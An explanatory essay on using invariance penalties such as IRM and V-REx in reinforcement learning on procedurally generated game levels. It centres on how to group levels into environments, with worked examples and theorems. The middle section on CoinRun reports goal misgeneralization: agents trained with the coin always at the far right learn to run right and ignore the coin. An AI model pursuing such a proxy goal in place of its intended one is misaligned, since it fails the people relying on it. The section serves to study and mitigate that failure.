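# Choosing the environments for invariance penalties on reinforcement learning levels

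## What an invariance penalty compares, and what a level is

An invariance penalty is a term in the loss that a machine-learning model minimises during training. It grows when the model relies on features that predict the right answer differently in different parts of the training data, so minimising it pushes the model towards features that predict equally well everywhere. The idea began in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. Several groups have since applied it to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. To compute the penalty, researchers must first split the data into sets to compare. Video games with computer-generated levels, a common test bed for reinforcement learning, don't provide this split, so the agent's designer must decide what counts as a set.

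### Agents, levels and seeds

An agent acts by a policy $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. In a video game, the observation is usually the picture on the screen. An episode is one play from start to finish, and its trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of those rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that shrinks the later ones. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. There are no labels for the correct actions, and the data depend on the policy, so an agent that dies at the first obstacle never observes the second.

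Much reinforcement learning research tested agents on exactly the game they had trained on, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent can pass such a test from memory. Procedural generation allows a stricter test. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes it as creating levels automatically from rules instead of designing each one by hand. A generator builds each level from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train agents on some seeds and test them on others.

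Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built the game CoinRun to measure generalization. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. The seed determines the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. For their work on regularization, they trained agents on a fixed set of 500 levels and tested them on new ones without further learning. With the deeper of their two main network designs, agents trained on 500 levels scored 99.2% on those levels and 80.3% on new ones. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 99.4% and 66.6%. The two scores came within a percentage point of each other only with 8,000 training levels.

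CoinRun then became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, the benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In every game the generator picks the theme (the backgrounds and sprites), and in most it also varies the layout and the placement or timing of enemies and other objects. Researchers usually train agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps on the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps on the easy setting, and then test them on the full distribution of levels. These numbers are a compromise to limit computation, since agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still reports its Procgen scores using the 200-level version.

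An agent can play 500 levels almost perfectly and still fail on the next one. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats a level as a fixed function, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same observations and rewards. An agent that recognises the level can therefore replay what worked there. It can recognise a level by its background theme or by its layout, for instance if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. The paper also proves that a policy which ignores such clues may earn less reward on a finite training set than one which exploits them, so ordinary training favours using the clues. A theme is a spurious feature if it goes with good actions in the training levels but need not do so in new ones. An invariance penalty is meant to discourage the agent from relying on such features.

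### The objective and its two penalties

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and each country's photographs form one environment. If 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in the other, the link between cows and pasture differs between the environments, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

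Write $e$ for an environment and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training environments. Environment $e$ contains inputs $X^e$ and answers $Y^e$, and $\ell$ measures the error of a single prediction. The average loss of a predictor $f$ in that environment, which this literature calls its risk, is $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. The predictor has two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor $w$, which turns the features into an answer. The notation $w \circ \Phi$ means $\Phi$ first, then $w$. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

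$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } v \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The upper level is ordinary training, which minimizes the total loss. The lower level is the constraint that the same $w$ must be the best choice on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately, where $v$ ranges over all possible final predictors. Grass fails this constraint because its best weight differs between the two countries. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the constraint means that among inputs with the same features, the average answer must be the same in every environment where those features occur.

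Solving this exactly would take an inner optimisation for every environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and called the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is reduced to a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The symbol $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ at that value. If scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$, the derivative is not zero and the penalty is positive. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. For linear predictors with convex losses, they proved that a shared best $w$ exists exactly when the derivative is zero in every environment. For deep networks, this condition is an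 approximation.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler comparison, V-REx, which uses the losses themselves:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the model's parameters, $m$ the number of environments, $R_e(\theta)$ the average loss in environment $e$, and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance of the $m$ losses. With $\beta = 0$, minimizing the objective is ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization. With a very large $\beta$, the objective depends almost entirely on how equal the losses are, and training may even raise the loss in the easiest environment to equalize them.

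Working through a small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that the two penalties can disagree completely. Let $X_1$ have variance $s$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One environment has $s = 10$ and the other $s = 20$. The stable rule predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ alone. A least-squares fit to the pooled data gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and $X_2$ a weight of 15/16, and it fails in any new environment that changes how $X_2$ depends on $Y$.

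| Predictor | Loss at $s=10$ | Loss at $s=20$ | IRMv1 penalty, both environments | Variance of the losses (V-REx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Pooled fit on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.0004 |

IRMv1 favours the stable rule if $\lambda$ is large enough (above about 41, if these are the only two candidates). V-REx favours the wrong rule at any $\beta$, because the stable rule's error is just the noise in $Y$, which is twice as large in the second environment. The V-REx paper reports similarly poor results in its own simulations whenever the noise in the answers varied. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) adds that if the stable feature takes a different spread of values in each environment, a predictor that uses only that feature can still have unequal losses, so V-REx may not select it. However, V-REx clearly beat IRM on coloured-digit tasks in which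 the mix of inputs also shifted between environments.

Both problems can arise with game levels. Cobbe and colleagues note that individual Procgen levels vary widely in difficulty even within one setting, so losses may differ between levels only because one is harder, for example because it has a difficult jump.

Memorisation is another difficulty, and I expect it to matter more for levels than for photographs, if only because training sets of levels are so small.

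*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total loss over the training environments is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in IRMv1 is at most $2L\delta$ in each environment, where $L$ bounds how fast the derivative can change with $w$. The bound holds whatever features the model uses, so a model that has memorised its training data incurs almost no penalty even if it relies on spurious features. The V-REx paper shows the same effect on coloured digits, where training for long enough without either penalty in the loss drove both penalties down.

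Results in supervised learning also give reason for modest expectations. Yoshida and Slavakis note that IRM and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training. In the V-REx paper's own comparison on VLCS, a collection of photos, ordinary training reached 77.4% accuracy, IRM 78.1% and V-REx 77.9%.

### What takes the place of the supervised loss

Both formulas need a loss for each environment, and an agent can be trained with several kinds of loss. Imitation is the closest to supervised learning. The agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and the loss in environment $e$ is the cross-entropy $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a^* \mid o)]$ over the trajectories from that environment, where $a^*$ is the expert's action. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, put this loss and three other imitation losses into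 IRMv1. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, they added spurious copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, and tested with random multipliers between −1 and 1. They judged the direct use of IRM "not good enough" and objected that it ignores how each action affects the states that follow.

Many agents also learn a value function $V(o)$, an estimate of future return. Its squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(V(o_t) - G_t)^2]$, where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, can also serve as $R^e$, and so can the error in predicting rewards. In the V-REx paper's reinforcement learning test, the agent had an extra network that predicted the next three rewards from the next three actions. The observations contained a noisy version of the state together with clean copies of one or two of its variables, scaled by 1 and 2 in the two training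 environments and by 3 at test time. Within any one environment, the clean copies predicted reward better than the noisy state did, but their relation to reward changed with the scale. V-REx did better than both IRM and ordinary training on the two tasks, averaged over ten runs. This is encouraging, though the environments differed only in the scale, which the experimenters had chosen.

The policy itself has no error to measure directly. Policy-gradient methods, including the proximal policy optimization (PPO) used in the Procgen baselines, instead use a substitute loss whose basic form is $-\mathbb{E}[A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)]$. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average in that situation. The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which to improve the policy, which suits a gradient penalty like IRMv1. But the loss's value does not measure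 how well the agent plays, so comparing it between environments, as V-REx would, means little. A designer could compare average returns instead, but the earlier problem with difficulty would return.

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) uses the two-level objective directly, without a penalty. It maximises expected return instead of minimising loss, and requires one action-predictor on top of $\Phi$ to be optimal in every training environment at once. Its algorithm follows *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), which gives each environment its own predictor, averages the predictors, and improves each one in turn. The stable points of this game are the invariant predictors, under a mild condition on the class of predictors. In one of Sonar and colleagues' tests, a robot in a grid of rooms had to fetch a key and open a door.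 They trained it with red keys and green keys, one environment per colour, and it handled new colours significantly better than a robot trained in the standard way.

### Two meanings of "environment"

In reinforcement learning, an environment is whatever the agent acts in. The Procgen paper uses the word for a whole game ("16 unique environments"), while the CoinRun paper often uses it for a single level. In invariant risk minimization, an environment is a set of data collected under one condition. Sonar and colleagues noticed this conflict and called the data sets "domains" instead, while Kirk and colleagues call a level an "environment instance". To avoid confusion, from here on "environment" means a set of data that an invariance penalty compares with other sets, and "level" means one generated instance of a game, fixed by its seed. An environment may contain data from one level or many,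 and the partition is the rule that assigns levels to environments.

### Four candidate partitions

- Each level can be an environment of its own, which on the hard Procgen setting gives 500 of them.
- The designer can deal the levels at random into a handful of groups and treat each group as an environment.
- Levels that share a known factor, such as the theme, can form an environment.
- An algorithm can infer the environments from the data, for example by clustering.

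None of these comes with the game. The designer gets a list of seeds, and a seed is an arbitrary label, so level 17 is no more like level 18 than like level 400. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize researchers for shuffling their data sets before training, which destroys the information about which relations are stable. Game levels are in effect already shuffled, because they are independent draws from one generator.

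In the experiments above, researchers set the differences by hand, as key colours or scaling factors. Procgen doesn't let them set each difference separately, because one seed changes the layout, theme and enemies together. Kirk and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks combine generated levels with factors the researcher can control. LSP-Env, a small platform game in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), does this. It lets a researcher change only the background and keep the task the same.

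Even a full record of the generator's choices would not settle how to partition levels into environments, because someone still has to judge which factors should not matter. Background colour is decoration in CoinRun, but in Heist, another Procgen game, a key opens only the lock of its own colour, and in Plunder the player has to use a ship's colour to decide whether to fire. An agent that learned to ignore colour would play Heist and Plunder badly. The partition also determines which spurious features the penalty can detect and how much data, much of it correlated, each environment receives.

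## Which misleading features a partition can expose

An invariance penalty can act against a feature only if the feature's relation to good actions differs between the environments. Write $\phi(o)$ for the features that a model takes from an observation, $a^*$ for the good action and $E$ for the environment that the observation comes from. As Lopez-Paz explains in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), if the loss is cross-entropy and the final predictor can take any form, the constraint in invariant risk minimization comes down to a conditional independence:

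$$a^* \perp E \mid \phi(o).$$

An invariance penalty requires that, once the features are known, also knowing the environment $E$ does not help to predict the good action. A spurious feature violates this condition if it is more reliable in one environment than in another. If it misleads equally often in all of them, it satisfies the condition, and the penalty cannot distinguish it from a stable feature. Because the partition defines $E$, the same feature in the same levels can violate the condition under one partition and satisfy it under another. Lopez-Paz, who helped to devise invariant risk minimization, calls the lack of a "golden recipe" for choosing environments a central obstacle to the approach.

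### Two hundred levels and three cues

An invented example shows how much depends on the partition. Suppose a game has 200 training levels, 100 with a forest theme and 100 with a desert theme, and success in each level depends on one choice of direction. The agent can follow one of three cues.

- Cue A, a painted arrow, points the correct way in 90% of the forest levels and 60% of the desert levels. It is spurious.
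- Cue B, the side with the wider ledge, is correct in 80% of the levels in both themes. It is stable.
- Cue C, the rule "go right", is correct in all 200 levels.

A simple penalty is the variance of a cue's success rate across environments, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_e (p_e - \bar p)^2$, where $p_e$ is the rate in environment $e$, $\bar p$ is the average rate and $m$ is the number of environments.

With one environment per theme, cue A has rates of 0.9 and 0.6. Both lie 0.15 from their average of 0.75, so the variance is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Cue B has the same rate in both themes, so its variance is 0.

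With one environment per level, every rate is either 1 or 0. The variance of a list of ones and zeros with average $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which gives $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$ for A and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for B.

If the designer splits the levels at random into two halves of 100, one half's rate is as far above the overall rate $p$ as the other's is below it. The expected square of that distance is $p(1-p)/199$, or about 0.0009 for A and 0.0008 for B.

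| Partition | Cue A (spurious) | Cue B (stable) | Cue C ("go right") |
|---|---|---|---|
| By theme | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |
| By single level | 0.1875 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Two random halves, on average | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0 |

Only the theme partition separates A from B. Under the other two, the penalty depends only on how often the cue is correct overall, and A scores slightly worse than B because it is correct slightly less often. A fourth cue that is correct in 70% of the levels in each theme would be perfectly stable across themes, but its per-level variance would be 0.21, so a per-level penalty would rank it below the painted arrow.

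The per-level figure still includes the difference between the themes. Cue A's 0.1875 is 0.0225 between the themes plus an average of 0.165 within them, while all of cue B's 0.16 is within the themes. The per-level penalty adds the two parts, so you can't tell from the total how much came from each. Random halves each contain about as much forest as desert, so the theme difference cancels out and only sampling noise remains.

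The penalties researchers use in practice do worse here than the simple variance. For a model that follows one cue with a fixed confidence, fitted to the pooled levels, the log-odds are $L = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$, about 1.10 for cue A and 1.39 for cue B. With the cross-entropy loss, the variance of the losses in V-REx and the average gradient penalty in IRMv1 both equal $L^2$ times the variance of the success rate. Grouping the levels by theme gives 0.027 for A and 0 for B, which correctly penalizes A more. Treating each level as its own environment gives 0.226 for A and 0.307 for B, so both penalties are larger for the stable cue. This happens because cue B is more reliable, so the model follows it with more confidence and each failure produces a larger loss.

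The theme partition has its own weakness because the theme is visible on the screen. A model can learn to follow the arrow with 90% confidence when the screen shows trees and 60% when it shows sand. Both confidences are correct for their environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero even though the model relies on cue A. Because the features $\phi(o)$ now include the theme, $E$ adds no information. Patel (2026) gives the general reason in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*: comparing environments is meaningful only for inputs that occur in all of them, and no forest picture occurs in a desert level. The V-REx penalty would still be positive, since the model's average loss is 0.33 in the forest and 0.67 in the desert, but it would also be positive if the desert levels were merely harder.

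### A cue that is always correct

Cue C scores zero in every row of the table because its success rate is 1 in each level, and therefore 1 in any group of levels.

CoinRun contains this cue because Cobbe and colleagues put every coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right end next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

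In another test, the end wall was permeable, which showed whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which suggests that its policy had learned to head right. Its value function, however, gave its highest values at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value function had thus picked up different misleading features, so penalising only the value error may leave the policy's shortcut in place.

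Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for an agent that blindly moved and jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the small gap plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that their own agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which also suggests that the coin had little effect on the agent's behaviour. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so their agent may still have been weakly drawn to the coin.

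Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, and the agent still ran past the coin. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues also trained agents with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level, and those agents found the coin anywhere in a level.

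How much variation is needed depends on the game. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. In another maze, the training reward was a yellow line. The agent was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Every reward in training had been both yellow and a line, so no grouping of the training mazes could have shown whether colour or shape mattered.

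*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go to the right end") is also optimal for the true goal ("get the coin"). Such levels give no training signal against the proxy. The paper's first theorem covers training sets that contain a few distinguishing levels. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If distinguishing levels make up a share of at most $\varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem describes the worst case, and the 2% result shows that ordinary training can do much better.

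All of these CoinRun agents trained without an invariance penalty. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help, which it could do when the detectability condition holds. Suppose we move the coin in 4 of the invented game's 200 levels, and "go right" still hits it in 2 of them, close to the blind agent's rate. If those 4 levels form one environment and the other 196 form another, the success rates are 0.5 and 1, and the variance is 0.0625. With two random halves, the variance averages about 0.00005. The partition therefore starts to matter once the new levels exist, and the designer has to know which ones they are.

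New levels can be informative even without rewards. Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent pictures from 50 levels with moved coins, but no rewards. Their proprietary algorithm used the pictures to form two hypotheses about what the training reward was for: reaching the right end of the level or reaching the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. With one bit of human feedback to choose between the hypotheses, the rate was 71.70%.

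Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead let an adversary look for levels with high regret, where the policy's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is off to one side, so the adversary keeps producing those levels. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any distribution of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on a fixed distribution, though they sometimes failed. For a cue like C, a designer who controls the generator should probably work on it before considering partitions.

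### Grouping levels by outcome

Levels come without labels, but they do come with scores, so sorting them by return is tempting. It creates differences even in stable features.

Suppose an agent follows cue B through the 200 invented levels and wins 160 of them. If we sort the levels by return into the best 100 and the worst 100, the best 100 are all wins, and the worst 100 contain 60 wins and 40 losses. Cue B's success rates are then 1.0 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.04, which is larger than the 0.0225 that exposed cue A under the theme partition. Cue B is as stable as it was before, but sorting by return has put all its failures in the same group.

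The problem is worse for a penalty on the value function, which predicts the return itself. Two levels can start with similar images and still yield different returns, for instance because of an enemy further on. Sorting by return puts the level with the higher return in the high group, so the same features go with a higher average return there by construction. Only a feature that predicts the return perfectly could satisfy the constraint.

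Sorting by outcome breaks modularity, the assumption stated by Patel that no environment may change the mechanism that produces the answer from its causes. The game's rules stay the same, but sorting selects cases by their answer, which changes the relation between causes and answer within each group.

If the designer measures difficulty by the agent's score, it is an outcome and changes as the agent improves, so levels would move between environments during training. Some difficulty is instead part of the level itself. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes a difficulty coefficient from 1 to 3 for each CoinRun level. Grouping by that coefficient does not select on performance. IRMv1 could use such groups, but V-REx's problem with unequal difficulty would remain.

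### How many environments, and how different

Two environments can expose a single misleading cue but miss a combination of two. Suppose the painted arrow has a signal strength of 2 in the forest and 1 in the desert, while a row of flags has a strength of 1 in the forest and 2 in the desert, with equal noise. Each cue's strength varies between the themes, but their sum has strength 3 in both, so a model that adds them satisfies the constraint while using only spurious cues. A third theme in which both cues have strength 1 would expose the sum, and no other combination of the two has equal strength in all three themes.

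Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general version. In their model the answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probability in every environment. There are stable features $z_c$ and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$, with

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment, while $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ do not. The learner has infinitely many samples of the mixture $x = f(z_c, z_e)$ and knows which environment each one comes from. The function $f$ loses no information.

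Suppose the mixture and the learned representation are both linear, and let $m$ be the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious features. If $m > d_e$, then under mild conditions every useful representation that satisfies the constraint relies on stable features alone. If $m \le d_e$ and the spurious features' means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent across environments, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint, and has a lower loss than the best stable predictor. Minimising the loss then gives a predictor that relies on spurious features, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have far more spurious features than anyone has environments. They extend their results to related objectives, including penalties on the variance of the losses.

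By this count, two themes protect against one spurious feature. The count does not carry over to 500 single-level environments, where it would give 499, because the theorem assumes unlimited independent samples from each environment and a level has only one layout. Splitting the levels into more random groups does not help either, because the groups' means differ only by chance.

For non-linear mixtures the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and reverts to ordinary training's solution everywhere else. It differs from the ideal predictor on a share of at most

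$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of the training inputs, where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the region around each training mean. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, that is fewer than four inputs in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so it barely registers the difference. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, the predictor relies on spurious features for nearly every input. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, and training may or may not find it. But an agent's network reads pixels and is highly non-linear, so this case is the closer match to game levels. It also resembles the agent that trusts the arrow differently in each theme, in that both recognise where they are and adjust.

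Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, shift the emphasis from the number of environments to the differences between them. Their data have $d$ dimensions, $k$ of them stable, and in environment $e$ the spurious part is $\mu^{(e)}$ times the answer, plus Gaussian noise. They collect the differences in one matrix,

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} \big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}.$$

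If $\mathcal{F}$ has rank $d-k$, so that the environments differ in every spurious direction, then invariance singles out the stable features, except in rare coincidences. Since $m$ environments have at most $m-1$ independent differences, full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. In the arrow and flag example, the first two themes differ in only one direction (more arrow, less flag), and the third theme adds the second direction. If all the $\mu^{(e)}$ are equal, which is nearly the case for random groups, no amount of data can identify the stable features.

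The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, with 16 spurious dimensions and only four environments, raising their measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features found from 20% to 100%. Collecting ten times as many samples increased that share from 70% to 100%. Under additional assumptions, the number of samples needed per environment grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the size of the differences, so halving the differences quadruples the number of samples needed.

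The image experiments support the theory less clearly than the simulations do. On coloured digits with no difference between the environments, accuracy on the worst-served group was 61% with IRM and 54% with ordinary training. With large differences, the figures were 84% and 76%. IRM therefore led by 7 points where, in theory, the penalty has nothing to detect, and by 8 points where it should work well. On two photo collections, IRM's lead shrank from 6 points to 1 or 2 as the setting became more favourable. Ordinary training also improved a great deal, so easier tasks probably account for much of IRM's improvement.

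Stronger assumptions about the data can reduce the number of environments needed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to recover the whole causal graph if the graph has no cycles, the mechanisms are invertible and the shifts between environments follow a certain pattern. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples in which two environments leave two candidate sets of invariant features and a third environment leaves one. To identify the right set, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) assumes that spurious predictors can't exactly make up for an omitted stable one, which excludes coincidences much like the one between the arrow and the flags.

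### What invariance leaves undecided

Even ideal environments don't force a model to drop every irrelevant feature. Under three assumptions, Patel proves which sets of variables pass the invariance test. The first assumption is modularity. The other two are that predictions differ between at least two environments for any set that contains an effect of the answer, and for any set that omits one of the answer's direct causes. The sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects. The smallest such set is the direct causes alone, but any number of larger sets also pass.

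If an agent imitates an expert that looks only at the obstacles, "obstacles" and "obstacles and background" both satisfy the invariance condition, so the condition alone gives no reason to remove the background. With unlimited data the background would be harmless, because it adds nothing once the model has the obstacles. But when there are only a few hundred levels, the background can help the agent memorise them, as Bertran and colleagues described.

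The fixed coin violates the third assumption. An expert's moves depend on where the coin is, but no training level changes its position, so a set that leaves the coin out still passes. Patel's simulations tested a method that keeps only the variables common to all passing sets. When the third assumption failed, the method's overlap with the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect. It mostly returned nothing, which is a safe error. A linear version of IRMv1, tested on 1,000 variables and five environments, selected none of the four true causes at any sample size up to 2,000. This result is not encouraging, though it comes from only eight simulated data sets with non-linear mechanisms.

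### Where game levels depart from the theorems

Most of the assumptions behind these results fail for generated levels, so the counts can't serve as design targets. A designer can address the first, second and last rows of the table by choosing the partition or adding levels. The others result from the game and the way agents learn.

| Assumption | Where it appears | In game levels |
|---|---|---|
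| The answer arises from its causes in the same way in every environment | Rosenfeld, Zhou and Patel | Plausible when one expert supplies the actions; fails after grouping by outcome |
| Each answer is equally common in every environment | Rosenfeld | Fails if one group of levels calls for more jumps than another |
| Observations are a linear mixture of the features | Rosenfeld's count and Zhou's rank condition | Fails for pixels |
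| Features are Gaussian | Rosenfeld and Zhou | Fails for themes, enemy types and other discrete features |
| Samples are independent or unlimited | Rosenfeld, Zhou and Patel's theorem | Fails, since frames from one episode resemble each other and levels are few |
| Environments differ in every relevant direction | All three, in different forms | Fails for random groups, and for the coin's position in CoinRun |

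Even the first row may not hold in reinforcement learning when the answer is a return, because a return depends on what the agent does later in the episode. If the current policy plays well in forests and badly in deserts, the same position in front of the same obstacle leads to a high return in forests and a low one in deserts. A value penalty would then treat the obstacle as an unstable feature until the policy improved.

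## How much data each environment receives

Invariant risk minimization concerns each environment's population loss, which is the average loss over all the data that environment could produce. Nobody can measure this directly, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out, so IRMv1 uses the average loss on the training data instead. Two environments with the same distribution will still show slightly different losses and gradients, and the penalty can't distinguish these chance differences from real ones. The chance differences are larger when each environment receives less independent data. This is a problem for game levels, because an agent may collect millions of frames but from only a few hundred levels.

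### A level as a single sample

In symbols, the fixed function with which Bertran and colleagues describe a level is

$$\tau^i : (a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) \mapsto (s_0, \dots, s_t;\; o_0, \dots, o_t;\; r_1, \dots, r_t).$$

Here $i$ is the level, $a$ the actions, $s$ the hidden states of the game, $o$ the observations and $r$ the rewards. The function is like a tree in which every action opens a new branch. CoinRun has seven actions, so a tree 47 steps deep has $7^{47}$ paths, more than $10^{39}$. But the generator fixes the whole tree when it draws the seed. Bertran and colleagues therefore compare the whole function, rather than a frame or an episode, to a single example in supervised learning.

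Their bound on generalization follows the same logic. If the values of all policies lie between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, the expected gap between a policy's value on the training levels and its value on the whole game is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\,\mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)},$$

where $|I|$ is the number of training levels. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}(I,\pi)$ measures how much the policy reveals about which levels it trained on. The number of frames does not appear. Four times as many levels would halve the bound if the mutual information stayed the same, while playing the old levels for longer does nothing to tighten it.

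Bertran and colleagues also give an example of how misleading one level can be. A game has a single state and many actions, one of which is rewarded more often than the others, so the best policy for new levels is always to take that action. But each level fixes in advance which actions are rewarded at each step. Suppose the best action is rewarded 80% of the time and each of 19 others is rewarded 10% of the time. Then at least one action is rewarded at 97% of the steps, and an agent that memorises the level can collect nearly all of those rewards, although the memorised sequence is useless in the next level.

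Frames from the same level also provide less information than an equal number of independent samples, because consecutive frames are almost identical. The policy determines which parts of the level appear, so an average over frames describes the level as that agent plays it. Bertran and colleagues found that in CoinRun, an agent trained on unlimited levels took on average 4.7 frames longer to reach the coin in the 500 training levels than a baseline agent trained only on those levels. They attribute the difference to the baseline rushing through levels it had memorised. Because the policy changes during training, the same level also supplies different data at each update.

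### What one batch contains

The PPO baseline in Procgen runs many copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, updates the policy on that batch of frames, and repeats. Cobbe and colleagues ran 64 copies on the easy setting and 256 on the hard one. The CoinRun episodes in Bertran and colleagues' tests lasted 45 to 50 frames on average, and the table uses the midpoint, 47.5. Other games and untrained agents will have different episode lengths.

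| | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per batch | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Episodes per batch | about 345 | about 1,380 |
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
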